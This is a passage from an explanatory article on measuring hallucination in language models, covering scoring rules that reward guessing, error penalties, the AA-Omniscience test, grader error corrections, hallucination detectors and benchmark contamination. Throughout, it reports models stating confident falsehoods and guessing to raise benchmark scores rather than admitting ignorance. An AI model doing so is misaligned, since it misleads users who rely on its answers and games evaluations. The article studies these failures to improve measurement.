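The share of all questions answered wrongly shows how often someone who asks such questions will get a false answer. The share of attempts that are wrong shows how likely an answer is to be false when the model gives one. GPT-5-thinking-mini is unreliable by that measure too, since more than half of its answers were wrong. Among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the share answered wrongly shows how often it states something false instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

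Abstaining can lower all three error rates. A model that abstains on every question scores 0% on two of them, and a model that answers only the question it is most confident about will probably score 0% on the third.

Developers and testers use "hallucination rate" for different rows of this table. In OpenAI's post, it means wrong answers as a share of all questions. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a knowledge test run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, it means wrong answers as a share of the questions not answered correctly. The choice matters most for models that rarely abstain. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* lists an accuracy of 0.46 and a hallucination rate of 0.49 on SimpleQA for one version of GPT-5. If that rate is again a share of all questions, the same answers would have a rate of 0.91 under Artificial Analysis' formula.

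These figures don't measure performance on ordinary questions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, most questions were included in the test only if GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinated on them.

### Why guessing beats abstaining under right-or-wrong marking

The singleton rate indicates how often a model will lack an answer, and the scoring rule affects whether guessing then raises its expected score. Under right-or-wrong marking, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this rule.

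Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or for abstaining, and a model is unsure which of k possible answers is right. If it believes that an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score for giving that answer is p. One of the k answers must be right, so their probabilities add up to 1, and the most likely answer has a probability of at least 1/k. Giving that answer therefore has an expected score of at least 1/k, which is always higher than the 0 for abstaining.

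A guess never scores less than an abstention and sometimes scores more, so guessing is the better strategy even for a model that judges its own confidence poorly. On 1,000 questions about birthdays it has never read, a model that always guesses would give about three correct answers and about 997 false ones, yet it would still rank above a model that always said "I don't know." Web search doesn't remove this incentive, because some birthdays are not published anywhere.

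The proof is about scores and doesn't explain how models come to behave as they do. Kalai and colleagues connect the two by arguing that developers use scores to choose training data, designs and methods, and so end up favouring models that guess. That is plausible, but developers can resist this pressure, since OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though its accuracy on SimpleQA was lower than its predecessor's. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) adds that Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, without separating the two causes by experiment.

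### How large a penalty changes the verdict

The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, the expected score for an answer with probability p of being right is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

This is more than 0, the score for abstaining, when p + pL > L, or

p > t, where t = L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. With no penalty it is 0%, which is the result proved above.

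Test makers can get the same effect without negative marks by giving t points for an abstention, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting t from each of these scores and dividing by 1 − t gives 0, 1 and −L, so the two versions rank models in the same order.

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses L points, the SimpleQA scores per 100 questions are 24 − 75L for o4-mini and 22 − 26L for GPT-5-thinking-mini. The two scores are equal when L = 2/49, or about 0.04. GPT-5-thinking-mini therefore scores higher if a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good. When L exceeds 22/26, or about 0.85, both scores are negative, and a program that always answered "I don't know" would do better than either model by scoring zero.

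The engineer C. K. Chow published the threshold in 1970. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) builds on it but would give credit for abstaining only on problems the model can't reliably solve. A model could then no longer earn points by declining easy questions, but testers would first have to establish which problems each model can reliably solve.

### Stating the rule in the question

A penalty that testers apply afterwards can't affect how a model answers if the prompt doesn't mention it. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose the "open rubric", in which the question states how the grader will score errors and abstentions. They tested it on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

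The experiment tests whether a developer would have reason to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, independently, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one; otherwise, it abstains.

The table gives GPT-5's average scores. The first two columns score the same answers in two ways.

| | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
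|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 with the check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

The difference between the first two scores in each row is the share of wrong answers. The check cut that share from 44% to 14% but lowered accuracy by 7 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. The same developer would have rejected it for the other models, because accuracy fell from 71% to 61% for Gemini, from 49% to 36% for Grok and from 37% to 34% for Claude. When the question stated the scoring rule, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero.

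The researchers used a different method at zero, which makes the reversal there less striking. A model told never to abstain can't use a check that makes it abstain, so in that condition it picked the better of its two answers. The comparison shows that a developer could keep a version of the check without losing accuracy, not that abstaining no longer lowers the score.

The table also shows that the penalty matters more than announcing it. With a penalty of 1, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28 even when the model had not been told about the penalty. Announcing the penalty helped mainly when GPT-5 worked alone, raising its score from 0.05 to 0.18. The exact version of GPT-5 is slightly uncertain because the instructions published with the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, list GPT-5.2.

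The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores when they worked without the check. A score is negative when c is less than L × i, which means the share of attempts that were right is below the threshold. The models were told to answer only if they were more than 75% or 90% likely to be right, but their answers were right less often than that.

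Kalai and colleagues also used a stated rule to separate knowledge from willingness to guess. Without a stated rule, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of SimpleQA right and o4-mini 20.6%, but GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63.2% of the questions. When the question included an instruction to make a best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's extra guesses added 5.8 percentage points of correct answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones.

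The research group Epoch AI has since made such an instruction standard when it runs a revised version of the test. Before this change, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the 1,000 questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, so their accuracy partly reflected how readily they guessed. In August 2026 Epoch began telling models that the test was "a guessing game" with no penalty for being wrong, and the average share of questions they declined fell from 15% to under 1%. Accuracy is now a fairer measure of what models know, but the results no longer show whether they would admit ignorance to a user.

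### What ten influential benchmarks reward

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined the benchmarks behind four prominent leaderboards to find out how common right-or-wrong marking is. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests. The other two each use a single test, SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam for expert knowledge. Together the leaderboards cover ten different benchmarks, nine of which give essentially no credit for "I don't know".

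The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a partly false answer.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which measures how far models' stated confidence is from their accuracy. Calibration error can't replace an error penalty, because a model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of zero.

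The researchers chose these benchmarks for their influence, so the results don't show how tests in general score abstention. HELM's wider collection, for instance, includes a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the right answer. Some newer evaluations also penalize falsehoods more heavily. In a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs with the company Harvey, a document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

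### Whether models act on a stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely attach a confidence threshold to their questions, so a test without a stated rule is closer to real use. In ordinary use, the model must also judge how serious an error would be, even when the user mentions no penalty. A wrong figure for how many people an elevator can carry is worse than a wrong guess at an acronym. Success on open rubrics would show that a model can follow a threshold, but not that it can choose a suitable one. The scoring also does not account for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1987".

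Other researchers have found that many models don't adjust to a penalty even when they are told about it. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 frontier models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which was 1, 5, 25 or 100. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, and one that gets 90% right and 10% wrong scores 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 per question. The models that Kalai's group tested responded more to the rule, possibly because a model can detect a missing fact more easily than a mistake in its own reasoning.

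A rise in abstention doesn't prove that a model is following the threshold either. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). He asked 500 factual questions with and without a stated threshold, and with and without an extra line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

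| Instructions | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The models' abstention rate depended heavily on the extra line and hardly at all on the threshold. Without the line, the models even abstained slightly less as the threshold rose. One version made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions in a larger set, for example abstaining at a lower threshold and answering at a higher one. An evaluator who ran only the 75% condition with the extra line would have seen 91% abstention and might have concluded that the models were following the rule.

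A model that already abstains 93% of the time has little room to abstain more, which could hide a response to the threshold. But Moon also tested eight other open models. In four that abstained between 38% and 66% of the time with the extra line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points. None of his models was at the frontier, so his results don't contradict the finding that four leading models abstained more as the stakes rose. They show that an evaluator has to vary the threshold to learn whether a model responds to it.

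Moon then applied the threshold outside the model. A program asked the model whether its own answer was correct, converted the reply into a probability using questions with known answers, and passed the answer on only if the probability was high enough. Coverage now fell as the threshold rose, with the system answering 46% of questions at the 50% threshold, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But the conversion didn't always work on different questions. When Moon fitted it to one set of trivia questions and applied it to another with many obscure subjects, the system scored worse at the 75% threshold than it would have by abstaining every time.

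Developers can also build the penalty into training. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, giving it 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed penalty for an error. The last two columns below are calculated from the published results.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 10 |
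|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 63% | 2.75% | 60 | 35 |

Training with a penalty of 1 removed nearly half the errors and lowered accuracy by only one point. Training with a penalty of 10 removed three quarters of them, but the model then abstained on about a third of the problems. Which version is best depends on how much harm an error does, so no single ranking suits every buyer. The researchers also trained one model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated, but it responded only weakly.

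Too large a penalty can stop a model from answering at all. In the same researchers' experiment with logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on everything. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a mathematical account of such collapses, which it presents as a caveat to the proposal for error penalties. Once a model always abstains, all its replies earn the same reward, so training no longer pushes it toward answering.

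### How AA-Omniscience scores models

AA-Omniscience is a well-known test that counts errors against a model. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models can't search the web. They are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better.

A grader marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response is partially correct if it is accurate but not at the right level of detail, such as "25" when the answer is 24.8. With p for partially correct answers and a for abstentions, the two main measures are

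Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. When the test came out, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth with a score of zero.

The two measures can conflict completely. Suppose a model is 60% likely to be right on each of 100 questions. It maximises its average net score by answering them all, which on average gives 60 right answers, 40 wrong ones and a net score of 20. Its hallucination rate is then 40 out of 40, or 100%. If it abstained on every question, its hallucination rate would be 0%, but its net score would fall to zero.

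A low hallucination rate also doesn't mean that a model's answers are trustworthy. In the original results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and GPT-5 had a rate of 81%, but Haiku got only 16% of the questions right, compared with GPT-5's 39%. Leaving partial answers aside, these figures imply that Haiku answered far fewer questions than GPT-5, and that 58% of the answers it gave were wrong, about the same as GPT-5's 56%.

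Readers can easily misunderstand the hallucination rate. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had the highest accuracy of any model so far, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to 0.86 × 43%, or about 37%, of all questions. Subtracting 37 from 57 gives a net score of 20, which matches the figure Artificial Analysis published.

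The published net scores and hallucination rates are enough to calculate the other measures for two rival models. The shares of attempts again exclude partial answers.

| Model, April 2026 | Net score | Accuracy | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempts | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 | 55% | 22% | 29% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 46% | 20% | 30% | 36% |
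| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 39% | 86% |

Of the three models, GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy, Claude Opus 4.7 has the lowest hallucination rate, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has the highest net score. Claude's hallucination rate is well below Gemini's, but when they answered, the two models were wrong about equally often.

### Current standings

The current version of the test is harder, so its scores aren't comparable with those from April. Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on both net score (67) and accuracy (79%). The difference between the two implies that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Wrong answers therefore make up about 57% of the 21% it didn't get right, so the model with the best net score has a fairly high hallucination rate.

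Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score is at most 64, because the top three net scores all belong to settings of Fable 5.2 and the third is 64. Given its hallucination rate, Carbon answered at most about 65% of the questions correctly and no more than 4% wrongly. Fable 5.2 therefore gives many more right answers and also more wrong ones. Even at 65% accuracy, Carbon would be the better choice only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. At 50% accuracy, the harm would have to be at least 2.9 times the good.

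LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, is close behind the Gemini 4 models with a hallucination rate of 8%. It can't store nearly as many facts as a frontier model, but it can achieve a low rate by abstaining. For example, if it answered 5% of the questions correctly, it would answer 7.6% incorrectly (8% of the other 95%). It would be wrong more often than right, and its net score would be about −3.

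A small model's tendency to decline questions may still reflect a real ability. OpenAI points out that a small model with no Māori can simply respond "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model with some Māori has to estimate whether it has enough to answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise reports that 4-billion-parameter models can estimate their own confidence about as well as frontier models. A small model that often declines could be useful for passing difficult questions to a search engine or a larger model, but a customer who needs an answer from it would mostly get none.

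## How mistakes by graders and detectors distort the measured rate

A penalty for false answers works only if the grader recognises them. When a question has a short answer, the grader can compare the response with a reference. A long response has no such reference and may contain dozens of statements. A program therefore usually splits it into claims, searches for evidence on each, decides from the results whether the claim holds, and adds up the verdicts. Each step can introduce errors.

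### From a long answer to an error rate

Suppose a response states that a firm was founded in Leeds in 1987 by two brothers, and only the year is wrong. A program that splits the sentence into three claims reports an error rate of 33%, while one that judges whole sentences reports 100%. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, judge whole sentences because splitting programs make mistakes. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, a test of answers about the news, extract more claims than they need, then discard any that make no sense alone, are too vague to check, combine several statements or distort the response. Splitting can work well. On ten HalluHard answers, Fan and colleagues' program extracted 128 claims, missing none that the two human annotators found and including only one that it should not have.

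Searching for evidence introduces more errors. Many studies use SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which was introduced together with LongFact. As Fan and colleagues describe it, a language model writes up to five search queries for a claim, reading the results of each before writing the next, and then decides whether the results support the claim. But SAFE uses only the snippets that the search engine displays, not the pages themselves. It may reject a true claim if the supporting passage is deep in a document or in a table, and it may accept a false one if a snippet is ambiguous. In one case, a claim about how certain hypothetical particles affect a rare decay cited a review that explicitly discusses the subject. SAFE rejected the claim because the snippets showed only that the review was about those particles in general.

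Huang and colleagues tested SAFE on claims from "deep research" reports, long documents that AI agents compile from many sources. SAFE accepted only 40.6% of the supported claims. Together with its published accuracy and precision, this figure implies that about 39% of all the claims were unsupported, but that SAFE would have labelled about 67% unsupported. SAFE probably does better on ordinary biographies, because these claims were unusually technical and the researchers had deliberately falsified about a fifth of them. The researchers' own program, which reads whole documents, was right on 83.4% of the claims, compared with 55.9% for SAFE. That comparison favours their program somewhat, because experts had revised the reference labels after seeing its verdicts.

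A grader can miss the deciding passage even when the search has found it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as graders on 1,913 claims, taken from language models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators checked each claim against web pages, and the graders labelled the claims supported, refuted or impossible to settle. The graders' scores, an average of F1 over the three labels, ranged from 0.44 to 0.60 without evidence and from 0.69 to 0.77 with the deciding passage. When that passage was somewhere in excerpts from up to ten pages, GPT-5.1 fell from 0.77 to 0.70, and the weakest open model from 0.69 to 0.46. A validation study that gives graders the right passage will therefore overstate how well they do in practice.

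Showing a grader the rest of the response can also bias its judgment of a claim. One open model labeled 54% of claims as supported when given each claim with its evidence, and 93% when also given the question and the full response, even though it was instructed to judge only the claim. The extra text affected the two commercial models in the study much less.

Grading is hardest when the evidence doesn't settle whether a claim is true. Annotators could neither confirm nor refute 559 of the claims that Niwa and colleagues collected, although nearly all of the 559 had candidate pages to check. They found support for 929 others and refuted 250. The error rate is 14% if unsettled claims count as true, 21% if evaluators leave them out, and 47% if they count as errors. Wilde and colleagues treat ambiguous claims as true, whereas SAFE counts a claim it can't support as an error, so their rates would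 differ even if both read the same evidence without mistakes.

Some true claims have no public source. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, avoided this problem by asking language models for his own biography and checking the answers himself. He knew, for instance, that photography was not one of his interests, which a search would be unlikely to establish. But even someone who knows the truth has to decide what counts as one error. Monperrus reports eight incorrect facts for GPT-4 in his text but seven in his table.

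Adding up a grader's verdicts on individual claims can magnify small errors. In NewsBench, responses from Claude Opus 4.7 contained 17 claims on average. If a grader wrongly flags 5% of true claims, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one claim in 58% of 17-claim responses that are entirely true. A simple total also gives every claim the same weight. Only a quarter of the claims in Niwa and colleagues' collection directly answered the question, and all six graders judged these less accurately than the supplementary ones. Anthropic's Sonnet 5, for example, correctly judged 67% of the direct answers and 77% of the supplementary claims.

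### How grader errors change the rate

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Sensitivity, se, is the share of false claims that it flags, and specificity, sp, is the share of true claims that it passes. If r is the true share of false claims, the measured share q is

q = se × r + (1 − sp) × (1 − r)

Suppose 2% of a model's claims are false, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Out of 1,000 claims, the grader correctly flags 18 of the 20 false ones and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 true ones. The measured rate is therefore 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three quarters of the flagged claims are true.

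The same grader can also make a rate look too low. At a true rate of 60%, the measured rate would be 56%, because the false claims the grader misses outnumber the true ones it flags. The two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of 33%. Grading errors also shrink the measured differences between models. If a developer halved the true rate from 2% to 1%, the measured rate would fall only from 6.7% to 5.9%.

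Solving the formula for r gives a correction that the statisticians Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

r = (q + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85, or 2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) apply this correction when the grader is a language model. Both estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of items that people have labelled.

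The estimates have to be very precise when errors are rare. If the calibration set contains 200 true claims and the grader passes 190 of them, the estimated specificity is 95%, with a margin of about 3 percentage points. The corrected rate in the example would be 5.3% if the specificity were 98%, and negative if it were 92%. With that calibration set, an evaluator could conclude only that the true rate was probably no higher than about 5%.

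### When the correction fails

The correction also assumes that the grader has the same error rates on the new material as on the calibration set. Suppose its specificity is 95% on well-documented subjects but only 80% on obscure ones, because supporting sources are harder to find. If 2% of claims are false in both groups, the measured rates are 6.7% and 21.4%. An evaluator who corrects both using a specificity of 95% gets 2% for the well-documented subjects, which is right, but 19.3% for the obscure ones. The model would seem to hallucinate almost ten times as often on obscure subjects, although the only difference is in the grading. Some of the extra errors measured on obscure facts may arise this way.

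NewsBench shows that a grader's error rates on a validation set can be badly wrong for other material. It tested its grader on about 300 claims, selected so that a fifth were unsupported. The published averages imply that the grader caught roughly 77% of unsupported claims and passed roughly 73% of supported ones. At that rate, it would flag about 27% of claims even if all were supported. Yet on responses from four leading models, it flagged only 0.85% to 4.3% of claims. Correcting these figures with the validation error rates would give large negative rates of unsupported claims. The validation set probably contained many more borderline claims than ordinary responses do.

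A grader's error rates can also differ between the models it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate in biology, but the raw verdicts from the grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points that excluded the true difference.

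The explanation is the formula's denominator, se + sp − 1, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates. When Fiedler estimated these rates separately for each model, the interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. Methods that rely more on human labels at least gave the correct direction for the difference.

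Fiedler suggests that evaluators publish J for each model and check whether it differs between models. That check would have exposed the problem in biology, but it isn't enough when two models are close. In mathematics, the models were only 0.3 points apart and their J values did not differ statistically significantly, yet applying the same correction to both still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

*Catching One in Five* (2026), which covers AI agents that carry out transactions, describes an automatic judge that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns and reported a failure rate of 0% on one batch. Correcting for grader error can't turn that 0% into a positive estimate, and the paper argues that without human labels the 0% sets no upper limit on the true rate. If human review has established that a grader catches a fifth of false answers, and the grader finds none in 300 answers, the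 company can rule out error rates above about 5%, compared with 1% for a perfect grader.

### How closely graders agree with people

Most validation studies report how often a grader agrees with people, which is not enough to apply the correction. The grader in the example above is right on 95% of claims, yet the error rate it produces is more than three times the true rate. A program that passed every claim would be right on 98% of them but would produce a hallucination rate of zero.

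Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The students agreed on 92.5% of decisions about whether the source supported the claim. Their consensus matched HalluHard's judge on 87.9% of decisions, a version of OpenAI's web search on 84.9%, and SAFE on 81.8%. HalluHard's judge and SAFE differ by only about seven claims. Because the sample is small and comes from ten answers in one domain, it provides only weak evidence about the judge's accuracy on medical guidelines, and none about coding, which has a separate grader.

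Many of the disagreements were about strictness. One student wanted the source to use the claim's own terms, while the other accepted the same idea in different words. The judge rejected one reference because the article ended on page 645 rather than 644. In a second check, a person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions on legal claims and agreed with 94% of the decisions about references and 86% of those about content. Those figures may be too high, because the reviewer knew the judge's decision before deciding.

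OpenAI reports that people agreed with 75% of the verdicts from the grader it used for its figures on ChatGPT traffic. Its staff inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. That is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the 75% figure if the claims were a typical sample. The grader flagged between 4.5% and 12.9% of claims on ChatGPT traffic, depending on the model. If people disagreed with it on 25% of such claims, then at least 12% of all claims must have been ones that the grader passed and people rejected. People would then have reported more errors than the grader for most of the models. The validation sample probably contained a much higher share of flagged claims than usual, so the 75% figure is weak evidence of how often people would agree with the grader on typical ChatGPT traffic.

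In newer studies, people often agree with each other much less than Fan and colleagues' students did. Two annotators agreed on 72% of 958 scientific claims in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026). In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two experts agreed on 69% of 129 facts, although they spent about six minutes on each. The specialists who checked claims for NewsBench scored 0.39 for agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

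Graders do about as well by this measure. VeriScore, a program that also relies on search snippets, agreed with people on 69% of the scientific claims. That figure may be too high, because the annotators worked mainly from the snippets VeriScore had found. The grader in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) also agreed with researchers 69% of the time on whether sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, it was more lenient than the researchers. NewsBench's grader tends to be too strict, so automatic grading can make models look either better or worse than they are.

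Agreement with people is a poor measure of a grader's accuracy when the people make mistakes. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two students agreed on 73% of 200 claims from biographies, while GPT-5-nano agreed with each of them on about 77%. If the students were equally accurate and their errors independent, each would be right about 84% of the time. A perfect grader would then agree with each student on only 84% of claims, and GPT-5-nano would be right on about 90%, more often than either student. But people probably find the same claims difficult, and if their errors coincide, both the students and the grader could be less accurate than this calculation suggests.

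Huang and colleagues measured experts' accuracy by hiding claims with known answers among those the experts were checking. The experts, who had published research in the relevant fields, were right on only 60.8% of the hidden claims. Of these 143 claims, 120 were false, so rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. The experts caught at most 73% of the false ones. After three rounds of reviewing AI agents' verdicts and evidence, their accuracy rose to 90.9%. When senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that NewsBench's grader had flagged and the specialists had called true, they judged 60% of the flags correct or defensible. These results support revisiting human labels when a grader gives evidence against them, although people who see the grader's reasoning may also adopt its mistakes.

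Monperrus tested automatic graders by giving them a list of known falsehoods about himself and asking which ones appeared in a biography. Having the list makes this test easier than most. F1 scores ranged from 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.93 for Gemini 3 Pro. A grader used this way can't find an error that isn't on the list.

### False associations that look like knowledge

Checking claims against sources is slow, so researchers have also built hallucination detectors that look for signs of uncertainty in the model. Some use confidence, such as the probability the model assigns to its own words. Others ask the same question several times and measure how consistent the answers are. A third kind, called a probe, is a small classifier trained to recognise falsehoods from the network's internal activity. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied how such detectors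 performed when a model had learned a spurious correlation.

The researchers generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people, each with a birthplace, a university, an employer and three other attributes. They linked each surname to particular attributes, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. The strength of the link, ρ, was the probability that a person had the attribute that went with the surname rather than a random one. The researchers trained small language models on half of the people, then asked about the birthplaces of 2,000 people the models had read about and 2,000 new ones created by changing middle names. A good detector would tell the two sets of answers apart.

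Some detectors did this well when ρ was 0. As ρ rose to 0.9, the performance of probes and confidence-based detectors fell sharply. The same happened when the researchers added the profiles to the training of an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters. Training models to say "I don't know" about unknown people also worked less well as ρ rose. The models refused fewer questions about unknown people. They also answered fewer questions correctly about people they had read about, mostly because they refused to answer. Models with a billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million.

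When ρ is high, a model's confidence is a poor way to tell its guesses from facts it has memorised. Suppose there are 100 possible birthplaces. If ρ is 0, a model that has memorised nothing about a person should give each place a probability of 1%, so its answer is easy to recognise as a guess. If ρ is 0.9, it should give the place that matches the surname a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 / 100, or 90.1%, which is close to the confidence it would have in a memorised fact.

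The experiment counts every answer about an invented person as a hallucination, which is harsher than real use would be. If 1,000 new people followed the same pattern, the model would be right about 901 of them, so one could argue that its 90.1% confidence is justified. But it would give the 99 wrong answers with the same confidence, so no threshold could separate them from the right ones. The errors would fall on the exceptions to the pattern, as they do for the model that decides refunds by looking for the word "receipt".

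Wang and colleagues also prove a version of this for kernel regression, a simplified model that approximates very wide neural networks. In their setting, some inputs carry a cue that predicts the answer 99% of the time, and the rest don't. With enough training data, a model that generalises well becomes confident about every input with the cue, including ones it has never seen. A model that only memorised its training examples would be confident about nothing else, which would make it easy to check but useless on new inputs. The theorem relies on technical assumptions and doesn't show how often large language models behave this way.

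To test real models, the researchers used SimpleQA questions. They could not control ρ, so they measured how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, and sorted the questions into five groups by this overlap. In two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, detectors based on confidence and internal activity did worse as the overlap increased. Most of these detectors were barely better than chance in the group with the highest overlap. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, the researchers could study only the answers. The models' reported confidence and the consistency of ten repeated answers both rose with the overlap.

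The results for GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 are weaker evidence than those for the open models. Right answers probably also tend to share Wikipedia articles with the question, so average confidence could rise simply because the models were right more often. The results for the open models avoid this problem because they measure how well detectors separate right answers from wrong ones. Overlap on Wikipedia is only a rough stand-in for a spurious correlation, though, and the five groups may differ in other ways, such as subject. The study also didn't test the models that have since replaced GPT-5 or use probes on any proprietary model.

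Models often recognise that they know nothing about a name, as with HalluHard's invented artworks and papers. Wang and colleagues' experiment is a harder case because it uses invented people whose surnames suggest a specific answer.

The same weakness affects methods that have a model answer twice and abstain if the answers differ, because a strong association can produce the same wrong answer both times. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, which appears with the phrase "computer scientist" far more often than the correct answer, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, does. A grader that checks the answer against a reliable biography of Adve can catch the mistake, however confident the model is.

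## How published tests age and what renewing them achieves

Even a test with sound questions, a suitable scoring rule and an accurate grader becomes less informative after publication. Its questions enter training data, and the best models approach its maximum score. Developers use its results to choose between versions of a model, and they fix the failures it lists while other failures appear or grow. Private, regularly replaced and program-generated tests each address some of these problems.

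### Questions that enter training data

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can raise a score only by a limited amount. If a model has memorised a fraction c of the questions and gets a fraction a of the rest right, its score is c + (1 − c)a, which is c(1 − a) too high. Memorising a tenth of a test adds 3 points if the model's true accuracy is 70% and 6 points if it is 40%. Equal contamination therefore raises models' scores and narrows the gaps between them.

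Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for contamination in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They took nine questions from each of its 57 subjects, 513 in all, and searched the web for the opening words of each question. They counted a question as contaminated if the snippets from the top five results contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the correct answer, word for word. By this rule, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated. Philosophy had the highest share, at six of nine questions, but with such a small sample the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 93%.

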